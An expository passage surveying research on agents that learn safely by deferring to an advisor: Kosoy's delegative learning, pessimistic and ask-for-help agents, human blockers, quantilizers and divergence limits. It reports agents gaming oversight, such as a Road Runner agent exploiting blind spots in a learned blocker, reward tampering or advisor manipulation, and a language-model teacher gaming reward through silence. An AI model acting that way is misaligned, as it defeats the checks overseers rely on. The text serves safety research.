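The constants left out of the table can be enormous. Written out in full, the factor in the regret limit is

Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4)

With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 1, it comes to about 98. Even if C is only 1, the limit on regret at γ = 0.99999999 is 0.98, while the worst possible regret is 1. To lower the limit to 0.1, the agent would have to plan about 900 billion steps ahead, or roughly 29,000 years at one step per second. With twenty hypotheses, it would have to plan about 83 times as far.

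These figures are worst-case limits, and an agent may learn far faster. In the example with eleven levers, there are about 40 million hypotheses, one for each way to match the levers to their effects. The formula would give a limit too large to be useful, but the agent needed only ten delegations on average. The theorem shows that safe learning of this kind is possible in principle, but gives little indication of how long it would take in a particular case.

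The designer also has to choose γ in advance, because η and T depend on it. An agent set up to look 10,000 steps ahead doesn't get a better guarantee by running longer.

### What the theorem assumes about the world

A finite number of states is a serious restriction. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in such a world could eventually ask for help in every state, while an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. They also point out that calculating the probabilities of the hypotheses is intractable without strong assumptions. Kosoy avoids this problem by allowing only a finite number of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues' own agent can handle infinitely many states, but it is only guaranteed to do about as well as its advisor.

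Simply allowing infinitely many states would break the theorem. For example, in a task where the agent has time to prepare, it might press button *a* or button *b* as often as it likes, then press *c* to end the preparation. It then collects rewards for as long as it spent preparing, in proportion to the share of its presses that were on the correct button. After that, it gets no more rewards.

A single wrong press reduces the reward very little, so an advisor who tosses a coin between *a* and *b* seems sane in spirit. But the agent can't tell from the buttons or the advisor's choices which button is correct until somebody presses *c*, and by then it is too late. No agent can be sure of more than half the possible reward, even with an advisor who never makes a serious mistake in any single step. Since the preparation can last any length of time, the world needs infinitely many states to keep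 count of the presses. With a fixed, finite number of states, the count can't grow forever, and its effect becomes negligible as γ approaches 1.

One of the agent's hypotheses also has to be true. Suppose the advisor never pulls a certain lever because it is fatal, but every hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of pulling it. The lever then passes the agent's check, and the agent may pull it without delegating. A robot that disobeys a surgeon because its model leaves out infection makes a similar mistake, but the robot has at least been given an order it could have followed, whereas Kosoy's agent would not ask for advice. Adding more hypotheses makes it more likely that one of them is true, but it also raises N, which has by far the highest power in the formula for Ξ.

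Each hypothesis must also describe the advisor's choices as depending only on the current state. A surgeon who follows a plan over several steps, or who becomes careless when tired, fits only if the state includes the plan or the tiredness.

Finally, the agent in the theorem must know from the start how much reward each state gives. It needs to learn only how to reach the good states. An agent that had to infer the reward from its advisor would need a much better advisor.

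Even a visible reward is useful only while it is accurate. An agent might, for example, reach a state where it can alter its own reward signal or manipulate the advisor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, reports in *New paper* (2019) that under certain further assumptions Kosoy's approach prevents both such tampering and harmful self-modification. The agent can treat a state with a corrupted reward as a trap by assuming that the reward there is 0 forever, whatever the signal shows. It then avoids that state just as it avoids the fatal lever, provided that the advisor's own actions never lead there.

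## What can be guaranteed when less is assumed about the advisor?

Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy only if its advisor never enters a trap and, in every state, has some chance of taking an optimal action. Other researchers have dropped both conditions, but their agents are guaranteed only to do about as well as the advisor.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent for worlds where the next event can depend on the entire history. The agent starts with a list of possible worlds and a list of policies the advisor might follow, and assigns a probability to each. Both lists can be infinite, and the list of worlds can include every world a computer could simulate. The true world and the advisor's true policy must be on the lists, but the performance results assume nothing else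 about the advisor.

At each step, the agent selects worlds from most to least likely until their total probability under its beliefs exceeds β. (This β is unrelated to the β in the choice formulas.) It then calculates each policy's lowest return across these worlds and follows the policy whose lowest return is highest.

Suppose a surgical robot assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three possible worlds. A familiar stitch would give a return of 0.7 in all three. A new stitch would give 0.9 in the two more likely worlds and 0 in the third, where it causes a fatal infection.

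| β | Worlds that count | Worst case, familiar stitch | Worst case, new stitch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | The two likeliest | 0.7 | 0.9 | New |
| 0.95 | All three | 0.7 | 0 | Familiar |

An agent that maximised its average return would choose the new stitch, which averages 0.81.

Such a cautious agent would learn little by itself, so it sometimes defers. It picks one world and one advisor policy at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the return the advisor would earn in that world. It defers if that return exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the advisor would earn 0.8, the agent's worst-case return is 0.7, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers 5% of the time. It also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case return of 0.

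Provided that the real rewards never fall below some small positive amount, Cohen and Hutter prove three things about this agent:

- In the limit, its return is at least as high as the advisor's would be from the same point onwards.
- The probability that it defers goes to zero.
- For any event in a very broad class, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause that event.

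The event in the third result can be a disaster that nobody has thought of or could define. The proof imagines a twin of the true world, where everything is the same until the event happens and the reward is 0 from then on. Until the event happens, no observation can tell the two worlds apart, so the twin never becomes less likely relative to the true world. If β is high enough for the twin to count, any action that causes the event has a worst case of 0. The agent then chooses something else or defers. The resulting limit is

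P(agent causes the event first) ≤ (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start. If w is one in a million, the agent needs a β of 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Disasters that are more complicated to describe usually have a lower w and need an even higher β, so no single setting covers them all.

The third result covers only disasters that haven't happened before. If the advisor causes a disaster once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it again. The first result doesn't fill this gap, because it compares the agent and advisor starting from whatever situation the agent has reached, which leaves out earlier harm.

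### Why the pessimist may still do better than its advisor

Cohen and Hutter give a small example in which the agent provably improves on its advisor. The advisor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the advisor averages 0.75. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time for any value of β, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will eventually choose only heads.

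The example also exposes a gap in the safety guarantee. If the advisor made every choice, an outside observer would probably never become 99% sure that the choices favour heads, but with the agent this is certain to happen eventually. At a high β, the agent is very unlikely to make the choice that takes the observer to 99%, so the advisor must usually make it when the agent defers. Similarly, an agent could create a situation in which the advisor's next move, though ordinary, completes a disaster.

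For realistic tasks, Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument that the agent would outperform people. Roughly speaking, an agent with a β of 0.99 acts on any pattern that its evidence makes more than 99% certain. They suspect that people very often miss such patterns in their own observations. But the safety result may require a β like the 0.99999999 above, and far fewer patterns are that certain. Making the agent safer by raising β therefore leaves it less room to improve on its advisor.

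The agent also avoids beneficial actions that have never been tried. If nobody has ever used a certain stitch, there is a twin world where using it ends all reward, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave the first attempt to the advisor. The agent can more easily surpass the advisor by choosing better among actions the advisor already takes, as it does with heads and tails.

Cohen and Hutter could not simply prove a stronger result, because the only stronger performance guarantee then known for worlds this general was asymptotic optimality, and an agent that meets it is eventually destroyed or incapacitated.

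No one could run this agent with a realistic list of worlds either, because it would have to update the probability of every world after every step, then search all policies for the one with the best worst case. Cohen and Hutter describe a way to approximate these calculations, but they are feasible only if the list is very simple. The performance results also hold only in the limit, so they don't show how long the agent would need to match its advisor.

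### An agent that explores only through its advisor

In a paper on the dangers of asymptotic optimality, Cohen and colleagues propose a less cautious agent called Mentee. It follows the policy with the best average return over all the worlds it considers possible, so it would use the new stitch and accept a 10% chance of killing the patient. It defers when it expects to learn a lot from watching the advisor. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, so the probability that it defers goes to zero. Like the pessimistic agent, it does at least as well as its advisor in the limit.

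Mentee is safe only while exploring, because the advisor does the exploring. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and enter a trap, and Cohen and colleagues give no overall safety guarantee.

Mentee was tested in a simulated grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that, once entered, took away 30 points at every step. The rewards were at least five moves from the start. The advisor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its advisor while deferring on about 7% of steps. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. As with Kosoy's levers, it was enough for the advisor to avoid harm without pursuing rewards.

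### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid the need for probabilities over whole worlds. Their agent needs only to recognise when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. This works if what the advisor does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)| ≤ L · (distance between s and s′)

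Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and a and a′ are the advisor's actions in states s and s′. L limits how much that chance can change with the distance between states. Suppose a doctor has shown the agent what to do about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, doing the same for a 3.1-millimetre spot adds at most 0.002 to the chance of catastrophe. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, this limit holds only if the agent's measure of distance places the two spots far apart.

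Small risks add up, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them safely. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the agent's total extra risk, compared with the advisor's, to go to zero as the task gets longer, not just the average per step.

Similarity alone can't achieve this. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the advisor never would. The agent must also know that the advisor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. For example, if the advisor follows one of eight known rules, an agent that always goes with the majority of the rules not yet ruled out makes at most three wrong predictions, because each mistake rules out at least half of those remaining. Infinite classes can also be learnable, as long as a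 good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes. Some harder classes also qualify if particular states don't come up too often.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that also have to do useful work. They build the guarantee in three stages:

1. They start with a learner that predicts the advisor's action at every step and then finds out what it was. They let it find out on only about k randomly chosen steps out of T, which can multiply its mistakes by T/k.
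2. They let this learner act only if the advisor has taken the same action in a state no more than ε away. Otherwise the agent asks. Each mistake can now add at most L · ε to the risk.
3. They show that any agent with such a small total risk also earns nearly as much as the advisor. An agent can fall behind by reaching worse states than the advisor would, or by acting worse in the states it reaches. The limit on risk holds for every suitable definition of catastrophe at once, so it also holds when "catastrophe" means ending up in the worse states.

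Suppose a task has a million steps, each state is a single number, L is 1, and the learner would make only one mistake if it always found out the right action. The settings Plaut and colleagues recommend are then k ≈ 31,600 and ε = 0.001. With these settings, the learner finds out the right action on one step in 32 and makes up to about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk. The total extra risk and the average regret per step are therefore both about 0.03.

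The result gets much worse when it takes more numbers to describe a state. With n numbers, total regret grows roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

If ten numbers describe each state, the average regret over a million steps is 0.53, ignoring constants, when the most an agent can lose per step is 1. Getting back to 0.03 would take about 10³³ steps. The share of steps on which the agent asks falls just as slowly. Both fall slowly because similar states become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. Ten evenly spaced questions can leave every point on a line close to one of them, but equally fine coverage takes a hundred questions in a square and ten billion in ten dimensions. A camera picture consists of thousands of numbers, although a good summary of it might need far fewer.

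Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that a set of recorded examples could eliminate many of the agent's questions. The agent also needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations, and reliably detecting unfamiliar ones is an unsolved problem in machine learning.

Even a perfect version of this agent would not be designed to surpass its advisor. It never uses rewards and learns only what the advisor would do, so it can't find out that another action is better. It is closer to an imitation learner with a safety guarantee. Unlike a learner trained with DAgger, it asks before it acts, so the advisor can prevent a fatal mistake.

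### How the guarantees compare

The delegating agent in the table is Kosoy's, and the similarity-based agent is the one that Plaut and colleagues built in three stages.

| | Delegating agent | Pessimistic agent | Similarity-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes an optimal action | Any policy on the agent's list; avoiding a disaster also requires that the advisor not cause it | One fixed action per state, from a known and learnable class of policies |
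| World | Finitely many states and hypotheses | Any world on the agent's list, including worlds that depend on the whole past | Infinitely many states, if similar states allow similar actions |
| Use of rewards | Knows them from the start | Observes them | None |
| Standard | Best possible policy | Advisor, from wherever the agent now is | Advisor, from the same starting state |
| Requests for help | Vanishing share of steps, at a known rate | Probability goes to zero, at no known rate | Vanishing share of steps, but very slowly in many dimensions |
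| Computation | Feasible with few hypotheses | Infeasible except for very simple lists | Expensive, but needs no probabilities over worlds |

Only Kosoy's delegating agent is guaranteed to surpass a mediocre advisor, but it also relies on the advisor the most. If the advisor is a surgeon who occasionally makes a fatal cut, Kosoy's theorem no longer applies. The similarity-based agent would still do about as well as that surgeon, but it could make fatal cuts too. An engineer who is sure the advisor is careful but doubts the advisor's skill has good reason to prefer Kosoy's approach, at least where the world is simple enough.

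### People who block dangerous actions

In all three designs, the agent decides when to involve the advisor. It is simpler to have a person watch everything the agent does and stop it when necessary. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with agents learning to play three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and blocked every action about to cause a "catastrophe", which the team defined separately for each game. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over permanently, while the agent kept learning from its score.

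The person only had to see a catastrophe coming and know one action that would avert it, and needed no skill at the game. The agent's playing strength therefore didn't depend on the person's. This worked because the team chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. In Pong, for example, the agent must not move its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and moving up always prevents this.

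In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing a catastrophe, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one the team had trained to seek out the forbidden area.

The method worked less well in Road Runner. The catastrophe to be prevented was losing a life on the first level, but an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of that level. An early Blocker worked until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training examples, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of what it had been, but not to zero. The agent had in effect searched for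 errors in a learned model of human judgment, as learners do when they overoptimise a learned reward.

The agents also never became safe enough to go without a Blocker. When Saunders and colleagues replaced blocking with large penalties, the agents still caused occasional catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a forbidden action in a given situation drifted between one in a billion and 30% as training continued.

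The cost in human time is

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the agent already avoided most catastrophes and attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations, the same training would take about 110 days. So the safer an agent already is, the longer a person has to watch it to collect enough examples of danger. Saunders and colleagues estimated that Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player can fall off ledges in many rooms, would take at least a year.

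Watching an agent also requires a different ability from acting safely. Cohen and colleagues point out that an advisor may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but still fail to recognise it when an agent begins it.

### An agent that outgrew its parent

Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, combined requests for help with a way to surpass the advisor, whom they call the parent. In unfamiliar surroundings, their agent proposes two actions and asks which is better, and the parent can reject both. The agent becomes less likely to ask each time it has asked in the same surroundings. They tested this in a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water, and counted deaths before the agent learned the best route:

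| Method | Average deaths | Requests for guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | – |
| Comparing recorded actions only | 47 | – |
| Also asking for guidance, but soon asking less | 15 | 25 |
| Asking for guidance almost every time | 0.6 | 49 |

The averages come from 1,000 trials of each method. About 50 well-timed questions prevented nearly all the deaths, though the grid is so small that the agent's surroundings soon become familiar.

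To surpass the parent, the agent asks it to compare longer and longer clips of the agent's behaviour. In another grid, the parent walks clockwise around a garden and waters about two plants in ten steps. It judges each clip by the number of plants watered in it plus the number the parent could still water from where the clip ends. So the parent prefers a single anticlockwise step if that step reaches an extra dry plant. The agent learns to take the best single step before the parent's routine takes over, then the best two steps, and so on.

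After 1,000 questions at each length from one step to four, the agent came close to the best possible performance. Ordinary reinforcement learning watered more than five plants, but only after Frye and Feige removed a bucket that makes all the plants look watered. The parented agent learned with the bucket present, and the parent only had to recognise that the better route gave better results, without having to work out that route.

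In Frye and Feige's paper, the parent was a computer program that calculated exactly how well it would do from every situation, which people can't do. If a person overrates the situation at the end of a clip, the agent learns to steer towards it, and asking the same person again won't correct the mistake.

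## Does what the advisor does not know still limit the agent?

Kosoy's delegating agent can approach the best possible policy because its advisor has some chance of taking an optimal action in every state. An advisor who has never heard of the best action, or is wrongly afraid of it, will never take it. The agent then can't tell the best action from a fatal one, so it avoids that action too.

The agent can still be optimal by a standard that depends on the advisor. It can do as well as anyone could using only actions the advisor might take, or as well as possible according to the advisor's beliefs. Both kinds of result can be called "advisor-relative optimality", though this is not an established term.

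### A drug that no doctor would prescribe

Suppose an agent manages one patient's chronic illness month by month. The illness has four equally common kinds of flare-up, and doctors treat them with three safe drugs. For each kind, one drug gives a month worth 0.9 and the other two give a month worth 0.6. The doctors don't know which drug suits which flare-up, so they choose at random and average 0.7. A fourth drug would cure the patient and make every later month worth 1, but the doctors think it might be fatal and never prescribe it.

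The agent watches the doctors and learns that the three drugs are safe. It then tries them on each kind of flare-up, keeps the best one for each, and averages close to 0.9. A doctor who picks one drug for each kind of flare-up has only a 1 in 81 chance of choosing the best drug for all four. But the agent never prescribes the fourth drug, so the patient loses 0.1 every month.

Kosoy's 2019 theorem doesn't cover this case, because the doctors never take the optimal action. Kosoy suggests a weaker condition in the comments on Michael Cohen's post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. The advisor needs only a small chance of taking some "good enough" action, and the guarantee compares the agent with the best policy made of such actions. Kosoy's essay *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* proves a similar result, with a chosen reference policy in place of the optimal one. The agent's regret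 goes to zero by that standard, but stays at 0.1 a month compared with the best possible policy.

### When the advisor's beliefs set the standard

In an earlier setting, which Kosoy calls delegative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent can't see the rewards either. It has to work out the advisor's goal from what the advisor does when the agent delegates. This takes a better advisor, whose choices must satisfy

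P(a) ≤ P(most likely action) · exp(−β · loss from a)

The loss is the return given up by taking action a and then acting optimally. A higher β means a more reliable advisor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* points out that no action must be more likely than the optimal one. The theorem also requires β to grow faster than the planning horizon to the power of 2/3.

With a horizon of 10,000 steps and a β of 1,000, a choice that wastes one step lowers the return by 1/10,000. The advisor can be up to e^(−0.1), or about 90%, as likely to make that choice as the best one, so it may waste almost half of all steps. A choice that ends all reward can be at most e^(−1000) times as likely as the best one, so the advisor practically never makes it. In a simple world, the agent only has to watch until it knows which action the advisor takes most often, then repeat that action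 forever.

Kosoy has described this approach as essentially imitation with the noise removed. The agent surpasses its advisor by avoiding the advisor's occasional mistakes, as would a model trained to imitate the advisor and sampled at low temperature. It can't learn a goal that the advisor is unable to act on. For example, if someone refuses to bet money on beating Kasparov at chess, an agent that could win the game can't tell whether the person expects to lose, dislikes chess or doesn't want the money.

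Kosoy then allows the advisor to be unsure how the world works, as long as they act well by their own beliefs and the agent starts out treating those beliefs as well calibrated. In the long-horizon limit, the agent's policy becomes the best according to those beliefs. If the doctors think the fourth drug has a 20% chance of killing the patient, they expect it to yield 0.8 a month on average, less than the 0.9 from the other drugs used well. Avoiding it is therefore best by their beliefs, even if the drug is harmless. If they put the risk at 5%, the drug would yield 0.95 on average, and both they and the agent should use it.

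Kosoy concedes that this is not as good as being optimal in the real world. But people deciding whether to build an agent can judge only by their own beliefs, and by those beliefs, building this one is their best strategy.

Some kinds of ignorance in the advisor don't limit the agent. Kosoy proves that an agent approaches the best possible return in the real world if that world is among those the advisor considers possible and the agent could safely learn to act well in every one of them. The doctors' ignorance of which drug suits which flare-up is therefore harmless, because the agent can find out by trying the drugs. Their ignorance about the fourth drug does limit the agent, because testing that drug might kill the patient.

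### Who could serve as the advisor?

A person who never enters a trap when working alone may still enter one after taking over from an agent. Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, gave Kosoy the example of an agent that is building a nuclear reactor with an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning as they work. The agent would have to keep the diary too, because it may only do what the advisor might do. An advisor wouldn't build a reactor without an explanation of how it works, so the agent wouldn't either. Taylor considered this essentially the same as requiring the agent to be transparent. Kosoy replied that transparency would at least follow from the set-up, without a separate technique. Neither offered a formal analysis.

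The advisor also has to be ready to act at any moment, which is unrealistic for an agent that makes many decisions a second. If the agent instead handed over several steps at once, the theorem's condition would be much harder to meet, because the advisor would need a reasonable chance of getting the whole sequence right.

Advisors can also become unreliable, for instance because somebody manipulates them or tampers with their messages to the agent. The theorem for delegative inverse reinforcement learning covers this case only if the advisor avoids such corruption as strongly as if the worst possible policy would take effect afterwards. Kosoy calls this condition much too strong, since by the time the corruption happens the agent may have learned enough to notice it and continue without the advisor.

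### How small a risk is small enough?

Cohen, who helped design the pessimistic agent, asked Kosoy what happens if the advisor enters some trap once in a billion times. In that case, the 2019 theorem sets no limit on how often the agent enters the trap. Kosoy replied that the proof extends easily to advisors who are far less likely to take an unsafe action than an optimal one.

Cohen wanted to limit how much more likely the agent is than the advisor to enter a trap, even if the designers don't know the advisor's own risk. Kosoy had no such limit. In delegative inverse reinforcement learning, the advisor's risk at each step is at most about e^(−β), while the agent's risk over a horizon of H steps is at most about H^(2/3) / β. With a horizon of a million steps and a β of 100,000, the limit on the agent's risk is about 10%, although the advisor's risk is negligible. According to Kosoy, the results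 differ because Cohen's agent only needs to imitate well, while Kosoy's has to be nearly optimal, which takes stronger assumptions.

Cohen argues in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* that no agent can be guaranteed to stay safe for its whole life. If an agent can learn any human values from evidence, some series of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays could, with a tiny probability, flip exactly the bits in its memory that produce this series. Cohen is willing to take that risk, but asks whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit.

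Kosoy answered that a regret bound is already stronger, because it limits the loss at a particular planning horizon. Another participant expected such results only in restricted worlds, such as Markov decision processes. Kosoy thought they could extend beyond these if the advisor never strays so far from the best course that getting back takes too long. One objection was that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible effects, so the assumption would hold approximately, and so would the guarantee. This reply is plausible for most of a doctor's decisions, but much less so for a decision to release a powerful new technology.

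### Dangers that the advisor cannot remove alone

Kosoy wants an advanced AI to be able to stop dangerous AIs that people could not stop by themselves. The 2019 theorem doesn't help with this because it assumes an advisor who never enters a trap. If a disaster could happen at any moment, every delay carries some risk of permanent loss, so such an advisor would already have to be handling the danger as well as possible.

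*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* requires the advisor to be sane only once the danger has passed. Until then, the advisor's actions may carry a small risk. If a good policy can end the danger quickly enough, the agent averts the catastrophe with probability close to 1, even where the advisor alone would almost certainly fail.

For example, suppose a bomb has eleven buttons. One always sets it off, and each press of any other button carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of doing so. Pressing the right five of those ten in the right order disarms the bomb, but a wrong press means starting the code again. The advisor knows which button is fatal but not the code, and so presses the other ten at random. Entering the code this way would take about 111,000 presses on average, so the advisor has only about an 8% chance of disarming the bomb before it explodes.

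An agent could watch until the advisor has pressed all ten harmless buttons, which takes about 29 presses on average. It could then work out the code one button at a time in about 73 more presses. Its total risk is about 1%. The advisor would almost never have entered the whole code, but it had pressed every button in it.

### Limiting how far the agent may depart from its advisor

Kosoy has also proposed dropping the requirement that the advisor never enter a trap. Instead, the agent would have to behave enough like its advisor that, if the advisor rarely comes to harm, the agent can't come to harm much more often.

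The idea comes from quantilizers, which Taylor introduced in 2015. A 1% quantilizer ranks the actions an advisor might take by expected reward and picks at random from the top 1%, in proportion to how often the advisor takes them. It is at most 100 times as likely as the advisor to take any given action. So if the advisor's actions cause harm of 0.0001 on average, the quantilizer's actions cause at most 0.01 on average, even if nobody knows what the harm is.

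*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places quantilizers in a larger family. The Rényi divergence of the agent's choices P from the advisor's choices Q is

D(P‖Q) = log(Σ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual penalty for language models. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x), and an agent that maximises reward under this penalty is a quantilizer. As α approaches 0, the agent is nearly free to maximise its reward.

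Over a long task, a limit on each separate decision isn't enough, because ten decisions that each allow a factor of 100 allow a factor of 10²⁰ together. Kosoy's version for Markov decision processes instead compares how much time the agent and the advisor spend in each state. It maximises

average reward − η · (largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the advisor's)

where η is the most hidden harm the advisor is assumed to cause on average. Suppose the advisor spends 0.1% of the time in a state with a reward of 1 and the rest in states with a reward of 0.5. Staying in the better state permanently would gain the agent about 0.5, but multiply the time spent there by 1,000. If η is 0.0001, the hidden harm is at most 0.1 and the move is worthwhile. If η is 0.001, the harm could be as large as 1, so the agent should stay close to its advisor.

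Kosoy plans to combine this with delegation, so that the agent learns from its advisor what counts as close. The advisor would no longer have to be sane, but the agent would be guaranteed only to approach the best policy within the limit, with an extra loss proportional to how often the advisor enters traps. A gradual measure of closeness could also cover an advisor whose values slowly drift.

The limit also prevents harmless improvements. In an example from *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't do it the way the person does, so its imitation of the person almost never solves one. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts, a 1% quantilizer based on it succeeds at most once in 10,000, even though the AI could solve every puzzle by its own method.

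### Closeness to a copy of the advisor

These limits protect against harms hidden from the advisor only if developers measure distance from the real advisor. In practice, they measure it from a learned imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail.

Suppose a surgeon never makes a certain cut, but an imitation of the surgeon, unsure what the surgeon would do in an unfamiliar situation, gives the cut a probability of 1%. The surgeon's divergence from the imitation is only 0.01. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation has a divergence of zero from it, yet makes the cut 1% of the time.

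Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can deliberately exploit this uncertainty. Their ideal imitator considers every possible computer program as a model of the surgeon and gives shorter programs more weight. Each model has a twin that behaves identically until some simple event happens for the first time, then does whatever earns the most reward. A twin whose program is 20 bits longer has about a millionth of the original's weight. No recording made before the event can reduce that ratio, as with the pessimistic agent's twin worlds.

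When the event happens, the agent can switch to the twin's behaviour, which adds at most 20 bits (13.9 nats) of divergence over the agent's whole lifetime. Training the imitator on more data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and running out of them takes extraordinarily long.

A quantilizer restricts unlikely behaviour more tightly than a limit of the same size on Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the imitation gives some behaviour a probability of one in a million, a 1% quantilizer can raise that to at most 0.01%, while the equivalent Kullback–Leibler limit, 4.6, allows about 38%. But the quantilizer restricts a brilliant new idea just as tightly if the imitation gives it the same low probability.

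The theorem is about an imitator that nobody could build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student replied in a positive tone. The team limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 units per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more turns. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, and staying silent after that added little.

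A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000, and the team doubts that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. Another language model rated the original teacher above the trained one in 85% of comparisons at a limit of 10 and 89% at 20. The agent did no serious harm, and its silence was not the kind of sophisticated strategy that the theorem concerns. But the result shows that a fairly tight limit can permit an agent to do things that the people it imitates would hardly ever do.

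The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the advisor. Suppose three models give one stitch 70%, 60% and 50%, another stitch 30%, 39% and 50%, and a dangerous cut 0%, 1% and 0%. The imitator uses the lowest values, 50%, 30% and 0%, and asks for help in the remaining 20% of cases. If the true model is among the three, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the real advisor. Kosoy's delegating agent follows a similar rule.

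Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator for a large language model. Even with one, the team expects only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", because an agent that has to stay human-like can't use every advantage it has. The danger they describe comes from optimising against an imitation. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would threaten humanity with extinction.

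### New combinations and new steps

The matched drugs and the disarming code are both new combinations of familiar actions. How much an agent can achieve this way depends on what counts as a single action. A new operation may consist entirely of cuts and stitches that surgeons make every day. The agent can invent that operation if each cut or stitch counts as an action, but not if only the whole operation does.

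Smaller actions give the agent more room to invent, but they also require more of the advisor. The surgeon would have to give safe guidance at every stage of an operation they have never seen, and Taylor's advisor would have to do the same for a half-built reactor.

The fourth drug can't be broken down in this way, because somebody has to give the first dose. But doctors sometimes test unproven drugs, starting with very small amounts. If the advisor would run such a trial, the agent can too, and a drug that passes could become part of normal treatment. An agent whose advisor would never run the trial has to leave the drug alone.

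The agent might instead change what the advisor is willing to do. Kosoy has outlined a scheme in which one person advises another, who acts, and the agent can take over either role. The agent can then make suggestions and learn from the ones people adopt. For example, someone who can't work out how to match up two complicated networks can still check a matching that the agent proposes. Similarly, an agent could show the doctors evidence that the fourth drug is safe, and if the evidence convinced them, they might begin to prescribe the drug.

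Advice can also mislead people, so Kosoy would have the agent learn from the human participants which kinds of advice are safe to give. If the case for the fourth drug depends on an argument that no human would make, the agent must not make that argument either.
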